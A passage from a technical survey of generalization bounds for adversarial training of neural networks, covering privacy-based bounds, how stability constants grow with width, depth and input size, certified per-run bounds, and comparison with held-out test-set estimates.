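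Batch sampling alone gives a very weak guarantee. There are finitely many possible batches, so a batch that contains the differing example usually produces a gradient that the other training set cannot produce. The privacy loss is then infinite, so δ must include the probability of this event. For single-example steps on the reference run, that probability is 0.80, and the lemma gives a bound of 0.80. With batches of 128, training is practically certain to use the differing example, and the bound is 1. Composition treats every intermediate gradient as visible, so these values might overstate the privacy loss from releasing only the final parameters.

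### Whether SGD is private by itself

Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, estimated the privacy of the final parameters. They trained thousands of small models on neighbouring datasets with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed almost always altered the parameters more than changing one training example did. They modelled the variation between seeds as Gaussian noise and compared it with the largest effect of one example.

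| Model | Parameters | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, theoretical sensitivity | 50–101 | 3.95–23.10 |
| Logistic regression, measured sensitivity | 50–101 | 1.25–4.22 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 511–817 | 43–87 |

Hyland and Tople note that their formula is a valid privacy guarantee only for ε below 1, so larger values only show how sensitivity compares with variation. If they were treated as guarantees, even the smallest would give a bound of 0.71 on the generalization gap, and the values for networks would give 1. Hyland and Tople attribute the high values for networks partly to the number of parameters. They also stopped training at convergence because they did not expect reasonable privacy after overfitting, but a bound on adversarial training has to cover overfitting.

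Most later privacy research studies algorithms that add noise deliberately. *Privacy of SGD under Gaussian or Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2024) proves privacy guarantees for SGD with added noise, where ε = 0 and δ is of order ln n/n. The lemma would turn these into a bound of the same order on the gap. Batch noise makes that proof harder but is not the source of privacy. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2025) gives a guarantee for noisy SGD that does not improve with more data, and leaves open how dataset size and batch size affect privacy in its setting. In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) do not need to know the gradient's sensitivity in advance, but their algorithm still adds noise at every update.

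### The parameter count inside the noise scale

He, Fu and colleagues treat b as independent of p, but a calculation they do not make shows that b must depend on p for batch noise. In p dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius u is proportional to u^p in any norm. Under the Laplace density, the length of the noise therefore has density proportional to u^(p−1)e^(−u/b), and its mean is pb. If the mean length is fixed, b must fall as 1/p, so ε_t grows in proportion to p.

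This also limits the ratio L/b. A batch gradient and the full gradient both have norm at most L, so their difference has norm at most 2L. Hence pb ≤ 2L, which means

$$\frac{L}{b} \ge \frac{p}{2}.$$

For the reference network, the ratio is at least 23 million. After a single step, ε_t is at least 920 and the bound on the gap is indistinguishable from 1. Keeping the bound at or below 0.25 for the whole run would require a ratio of at most 5.4, which limits the model to ten parameters. The smaller ratios in the earlier table are therefore impossible for a large network under the paper's noise model.

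Part of this growth comes from considering the worst possible output. In Steinke's example with k independent Laplace values, the privacy loss reaches its maximum only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2^(−k). Gaussian noise allows a less pessimistic calculation. If its standard deviation is σ in every coordinate, and changing one example moves the gradient by 2L/n, Steinke's formula gives a mean privacy loss of 2L²/(n²σ²) per step. Noise of root-mean-square length 2L has σ = 2L/√p, so the mean loss over T steps is

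$$\frac{Tp}{2n^2}.$$

On the reference run this is 736, and the bound on the gap is again practically 1. For a much smaller model, the bound is about

$$0.4\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}.$$

The last factor is the parameter-counting expression from uniform convergence. The bound stays at or below 0.25 only if the model has at most about 12,700 parameters. It grows with √p instead of p, but it still depends on the number of parameters.

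### Adding the noise deliberately

The dependence on p disappears if the training algorithm adds noise with a fixed σ to every coordinate. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024) describes the standard method, differentially private SGD, which clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum over the batch. Clipping guarantees a finite L, and the algorithm sets σ, so the privacy guarantee no longer depends on a model of batch noise.

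For a simplified version that uses the full training set at each of 80,000 steps, a bound of 0.25 requires σ to be about 0.018L. This value does not depend on p, but in 46 million dimensions the resulting noise vector is about 120 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. Like the smoothing noise of Xing and colleagues, it can therefore raise the training loss.

The growth with T may also be avoidable when the algorithm adds its own noise. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) proves that for smooth convex losses over a bounded region, the privacy loss stops growing after a short initial period. Earlier analyses of the same setting had it increasing forever. The theorem does not cover adversarial training of networks, where the loss is neither convex nor smooth.

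## How the constants change with width, depth and input size

The privacy bound of He, Fu and colleagues does not contain the parameter count p explicitly, but it depends on p through the scale of the batch noise. The stability bounds could also depend on p indirectly, through the constants L, β and L_z. The calculations so far have mostly set these constants to 1, but in a real network they depend on the architecture and the weights. For a two-layer network, they can be worked out by hand.

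### A two-layer network

Take a network with m hidden units and one output,

$$f(x) = \sum_{s=1}^{m} a_s\,\varphi(\langle w_s, x\rangle), \qquad |a_s| = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

Training changes the hidden weights w_s but not the output weights a_s. The activation φ is a smoothed ReLU whose slope is at most 1 and changes by at most H per unit change in its argument. Every permitted input, perturbed or not, has Euclidean length at most C. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−yf)) for labels y = ±1, so its slope in f is at most 1 and its second derivative is at most 1/4.

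1. The gradient of f with respect to w_s is a_s φ′x, which has length at most C/√m. The squares of the m lengths add up to at most C², so L is at most C.
2. No term of f contains two different hidden units. The matrix of second derivatives of f therefore has a separate block for each unit, and its norm is that of the largest block, at most HC²/√m.
3. The second derivative of the loss has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the logistic function, is never negative and is at most C²/4. The other comes from the curvature of f, is at most HC²/√m in size and can be negative.

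If the output weights are ±1 instead of ±1/√m, the output and its derivatives are √m times larger. The table compares the two cases and gives values for m = 10,000 and C = H = 1.

| Constant | Output weights ±1/√m | Value | Output weights ±1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | C | 1 | C√m | 100 |
| β | C²/4 + HC²/√m | 0.26 | mC²/4 + HC² | 2,501 |
| Largest negative curvature | HC²/√m | 0.01 | HC² | 1 |

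With the scaling, L and β stay bounded as the network widens, and the loss becomes almost convex. Without it, L² grows in proportion to m, and the standard term of the convex stability bound for the reference run rises from 0.032 to 320. Dividing the step size by m cancels this increase, so how a bound changes with width depends on both the network and the step size.

Freezing the output weights also keeps L from depending on the width. The derivative of f with respect to a_s is φ(⟨w_s, x⟩), which does not shrink as m grows. With standard Gaussian hidden weights and inputs of length 1, the vector of these m derivatives has length about √(m/2), or 71 in the example. Training both layers at the same step size would therefore make L depend on the width again.

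L_z is harder to control. Differentiating the parameter gradient with respect to the input gives

$$L_z \le 1 + \frac{C\Lambda}{4} + \frac{HC\|W\|_2}{\sqrt m},$$

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm of the hidden weights and Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to its input. Λ can be as large as ‖W‖₂, which is about √m + √d for standard Gaussian weights. The random signs of the output weights mostly cancel at initialization, but training can undo this. L_z therefore has no upper limit unless something limits the weights.

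### A theorem that derives its constants

Zhang et al. analysed adversarial training of this network in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks with Smooth Activation*. They derived the constants from the architecture instead of assuming them. They place no conditions on the data distribution beyond bounded inputs, and the starting weights can be anything, including those of a pretrained network. The attack may fall short of the highest possible loss by up to ω. For gradient descent on the full training set, the distance between two runs satisfies

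$$\|W_T-W_T'\|_F^2 \le e^{\,1+2HC^2\alpha T/\sqrt m}\left(4C^2\alpha^2(T+1) + \frac{4C^2\alpha^2(T+1)^2}{n^2} + 4\omega\alpha(T+1)\right).$$

The proof follows the one for non-smooth convex losses. The first term in the brackets comes from kinks in the adversarial loss, and the exponential factor accounts for the small negative curvature. The theorem requires

$$m \ge H^2C^4\alpha^2(T+1)^2,$$

which keeps the exponential factor below e³. The parameter count does not make this bound worse. It returns as a minimum width, and extra units beyond that minimum lower the bound slightly.

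With α and T from the reference run and C = H = 1, the minimum width is 640,000 hidden units, or about 2 billion weights for CIFAR-10 images. With an exact attack, the bound on the gap is 25 at that width and 9.3 in the limit of infinite width. A sharper approximation to ReLU has a larger H, and the minimum width grows as H². An inexact attack adds a term that is no larger than the kink term as long as ω is at most αC².

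The theorem avoids the problem of unbounded weights by not using L_z. But the radius ρ then enters only through C, so the theorem shares the main weakness of Bassily and colleagues' non-smooth bound.

Zhang et al. also prove a multiplicative bound. The slope of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself, so a swap has little effect on an example that the network already classifies confidently. If s_W is the largest distance between two runs on neighbouring training sets and Cs_W is below 1, then

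$$\mathbb{E}\,R_D \le \frac{1}{1-Cs_W}\,\mathbb{E}\,R_S.$$

A network with a very low robust training loss therefore also has a low robust test loss. However, to guarantee that the test loss is at most 10% higher than the training loss after 80,000 steps, the step size must be at most 0.0001, even for an infinitely wide network. The step sizes then add up to less than 8, compared with 800 for the reference run.

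Whether so little training is enough depends on the starting weights. With step sizes of order 1/(C²√T), the best expected robust loss during training is at most 1.1 times that of any comparison network W, plus terms of order 1/√T that grow with the squared distance from the starting weights to W. If a nearly perfect robust network is close to the starting weights, this loss can be of order 1/n, but reaching it takes order n² steps and order n² hidden units. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, that means 2.5 billion steps and 2.5 billion hidden units.

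Two variants avoid the kink term. One replaces the training loss with its Moreau envelope, which lowers the bound on the reference run to 0.11 in the limit of infinite width, but the bound is still 5.8 at the minimum width. Both values assume that the inner problem is solved exactly. With an envelope parameter of 0.01, the inner loss would have to be within about 4 × 10⁻¹² of its minimum for the error to add no more than 0.1.

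The other variant makes a single pass of SGD over fresh examples and needs no stability argument. With α = 0.01, 50,000 examples and an exact attack, the best expected robust loss during the pass exceeds that of W by at most ‖W − W₀‖²/500 + 0.005. This bound is small if W is close to W₀, but it assumes that each example is used only once, and ordinary adversarial training reuses its images many times.

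The paper contains no experiments. Its theorems cover two-layer networks with smooth activations and fixed output weights, and Zhang et al. leave deeper networks to future work.

### Depth and input size

In a deep network, the constants multiply from layer to layer. The simplest example is a chain of k single weights, f = w_k⋯w₂w₁x, with |x| = 1 and every weight at most w in size. The derivative with respect to one weight is the product of all the others. Suppose that the loss has slope 1 in f. Then

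$$L = L_z = \sqrt k\,w^{k-1}, \qquad \beta = (k-1)\,w^{k-2}.$$

The last column shows how L² would affect the standard term of the convex bound on the reference run. The chain is not convex, so these values only indicate scale.

| Depth k | Largest weight w | L and L_z | β | 0.032 L² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 34 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 33 | 1.1 |
| 34 | 1.1 | 135 | 700 | 590 |
| 34 | 1.5 | 3.8 million | 14 million | 4.6 × 10¹¹ |

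At 34 layers, the term is already above 1 even when no weight exceeds 1. For layers with many units, the same argument uses spectral norms instead of single weights, so the stability constants contain the same products as the spectral-norm bounds.

Input size affects the constants through the Euclidean length of the images and through the attack. In the two-layer network, L can be as large as the length of the longest image, which can reach √d, or about 55 on CIFAR-10. At that value, the standard term rises from 0.032 to 98. Under an ℓ∞ attack, L_z can also contain a factor of √d, as it does for the linear loss. This factor would raise the adversarial term in the convex bound of Xiao and colleagues from 50 to about 2,800.

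Dividing every pixel by √d removes both factors, because it shrinks the images and the perturbations equally. But the first layer then needs weights √d times larger to compute the same function, so training may have to move the weights √d times further. For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues' bound on the expected loss contains the product of that distance and L, and rescaling doesn't change this product.

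### Measured constants

These products are computed as if every layer stretched the same input as much as it can. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how far networks are from this worst case after ordinary training without explicit regularization. They bounded Λ, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input, from below by the largest input gradient found on the training examples and from above by the product of the layers' constants.

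For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was on the order of 10²⁷ before training. Vision transformers have no finite product, because attention multiplies functions of the input together.

The true value seems to be close to the lower bound. In a two-dimensional problem with three classes, the largest gradient on the training points was 136 and the product was 389. A search over a million points covering the input region found a maximum of 144. On ImageNet, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients for a ResNet-18 and tested a million mixtures of them. The gradients on the mixtures were larger than on ordinary training images, but less than twice as large.

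Training increases the Lipschitz constant considerably. In fully connected networks trained on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, its lower bound grew 63-fold at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536. Khromov and Singh also report double descent: as width increases, the upper and lower bounds both rise, then fall once the network is wide enough. A larger network can therefore have a smaller constant, which fits Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness.

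Stability theorems need constants for the parameters as well as the input, but the two are related. In a fully connected network, let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights W₁ has length ‖g‖‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg. Hence

$$\|\nabla_{W_1} f\| \ge \frac{\|x\|\,\|\nabla_x f\|}{\|W_1\|_2}.$$

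A large input gradient therefore implies a large parameter gradient, unless the first layer's norm ‖W₁‖₂ accounts for most of the input gradient's size. If the input gradient grows 40-fold and ‖W₁‖₂ only doubles, this lower limit on the parameter gradient grows 20-fold. A term containing L² could then grow 400-fold during training.

A stability theorem needs a worst-case constant, so inserting a measured value does not give a valid bound. Some other generalization bounds do use local quantities. In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) bounded the ordinary (non-adversarial) loss by dividing the input space into cells and considering how much the loss varies within each cell. Earlier bounds used the largest variation over all cells, which is 1 if any cell contains both a correct and an incorrect prediction. They instead averaged the variation over cells,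 weighting each cell by its share of the training examples. Two of their bounds were often non-vacuous for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

### ReLU networks and the smoothness assumption

The stability theorems that assume a smooth ordinary loss do not strictly apply to the networks in most experiments, because a ReLU unit has no finite H. Xiao and colleagues defend the assumption by citing Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2019) and Du and colleagues (2019), who show that the loss of over-parameterized networks is semi-smooth, meaning smooth apart from an additional error term.

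The two-layer network shows how width helps. When one ReLU unit switches on or off, the parameter gradient jumps by at most C/√m, which is tiny in a wide network. But a change in the weights can switch many units at once. With standard Gaussian hidden weights, inputs of length 1 and a loss of slope 1, the most damaging change of length D switches the units that are closest to their thresholds. Counting those units gives a change in the gradient of about

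$$1.1\,D^{1/3}\,m^{-1/6}.$$

A smooth loss would allow a change of at most βD. For small D, D^(1/3) is much larger than D, so no fixed β is enough. The approximate smoothness condition can absorb the difference into η, but the factor m^(−1/6) falls slowly as m grows. At D = 1 and m = 640,000, the change is 0.12, about twice the 0.063 that the attack contributes to η on the reference run with L_z = 1. Reducing the change to a tenth of the attack's contribution would take about 30 trillion hidden units.

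The calculation also assumes that the weights stay close to their random starting values. The 40-fold growth that Khromov and Singh measured even at width 65,536 shows that training moves a network far from its initial behaviour. Zhang et al. also cite Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), who proved that adversarial robustness is at odds with training that stays close to initialization. A wide network's loss may be nearly smooth close to initialization, but the network may have to move away from that region to become robust.

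### Vision transformers under a data model

Another way to avoid worst-case constants is to assume a particular data distribution. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for a transformer with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. Each artificial image consists of a few patches. One patch contains one of two fixed signal vectors of length μ, and the choice of vector determines the label. The other patches contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to both signals, with standard deviation σ per coordinate. An attacker can move each patch by a Euclidean distance of up to ρ.

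They prove that, with high probability, gradient descent with exact attacks reaches any chosen low robust training loss. Written in terms of μ and σ, their bound on the robust test error is

$$\exp\left(-c\,\frac{(\mu-\rho)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant c. The attacker can cancel a length ρ of the signal, and what remains must stand out from the noise. If the bound is 10⁻⁸ without an attack, it is 10⁻² when ρ is half of μ. Neither p nor the patch dimension d appears explicitly.

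The radius also changes what the network learns. At small radii, attention learns to pick out the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. At larger radii, up to order μ, the perturbations cancel the updates to attention, which stays nearly uniform, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still generalize, but it needs more data or a stronger signal. At radii above order μ, the robust error can be large.

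The theorem requires d to be at least of order n⁴ divided by the fourth power of the target training loss. For 50,000 examples and a target of 0.1, that is about 6 × 10²² coordinates per patch, ignoring constants and logarithms, while an entire CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 coordinates. The labels in this model contain no noise, so the theorem does not show that the network can fit wrong labels harmlessly, which is what benign overfitting usually means.

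Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with their predictions. But nobody can determine μ and σ for real images, so the formula gives no numerical guarantee for them. An earlier result by Wang, Zhang and Arora for adversarially trained two-layer networks also depends on an assumption about the distribution, whereas stability bounds hold for every distribution.

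### Computing stability for a particular run

If the general constants are too large, one might instead compute a stability bound for one particular training run. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) used abstract gradient training to do this in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*. The method keeps an interval for every parameter and updates it at each training step. The final intervals are guaranteed to contain the parameters that training would produce on any dataset that differs from the observed one in at most k examples. Passing a test example through the network with these intervals as weights then gives a bound on how much the loss on that example can vary.

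A certificate for one dataset doesn't by itself bound the expected gap, which is an average over datasets. The method therefore also considers datasets further away and discounts them according to their distance. Let U_k be a certified limit on the stability of every dataset within k replacements of the observed one. With the default discount, and with probability at least 1 − q over the observed dataset,

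$$\text{gap} \le e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/q)/2}\,+\,1/8}\;\max_{0\le k\le n} U_k\,e^{-k/\sqrt n}.$$

At q = 0.05, the factor in front is 3.9. With 50,000 examples, a dataset with 224 replacements is discounted only by a factor of e, so the certificates must stay small even with hundreds of replacements at once. If U_k grows in proportion to (k + 1)/n, the bound falls as 1/√n.

The method requires only finite intervals, not convexity, smoothness or a known Lipschitz constant. In their experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker clipped gradients at a maximum size, and smaller limits gave tighter bounds. They tested the method on small classifiers, including one that separates odd from even MNIST digits and others that use the outputs of a frozen ResNet-18 or language model. Most had a single hidden layer of 16 units, and the image and text experiments used 500 training examples. The bounds were orders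 of magnitude tighter than other guaranteed bounds and competitive with numerical estimates that offer no guarantee. Computing 100 values of k for 100 training steps took 2 to 3.5 seconds.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker do not cover adversarial training. Extending their work to it seems possible, because interval methods can also represent an input by the box of its permitted perturbations. The result would hold for any attack within the box, so it would be the same for PGD and random noise.

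Network size remains the main obstacle. The uncertainty in a unit's output adds up over all its incoming weights, and uncertainty carries over from each layer to the next. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker found that the bounds became looser with depth, and they warn that long training can make them vacuous. The MNIST classifier has fewer than 1,000 parameters, while the reference network has 46 million.

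### Comparison with a held-out test set

The data-dependent version of this certificate uses a separate validation set of 500 or 1,000 examples. Such a set can also estimate the trained network's error directly. For a fixed network and a fixed attack, the measured test error is an average of independent zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 examples, the measured error is within

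$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.014$$

of the true error with 95% confidence. That is 1.4 percentage points, whatever the width, depth, input size or training length. None of the stability bounds calculated for the reference run comes close to this precision without assuming small constants. Using the same test set to choose among 200 checkpoints raises the margin only to 2.1 points.

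However, a held-out set can't show why the gap grows with ρ or predict the effect of a different step size before training. It also measures robustness only to the attack used. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18 in PRBench, switching to AutoAttack lowered measured robustness by 3.1 points, more than twice the sampling margin.

A stability bound for the exact adversarial loss covers every attack within the radius, but it limits only the difference between test and training loss. Bounding the test loss also requires the exact adversarial loss on the training set, which PGD can underestimate.
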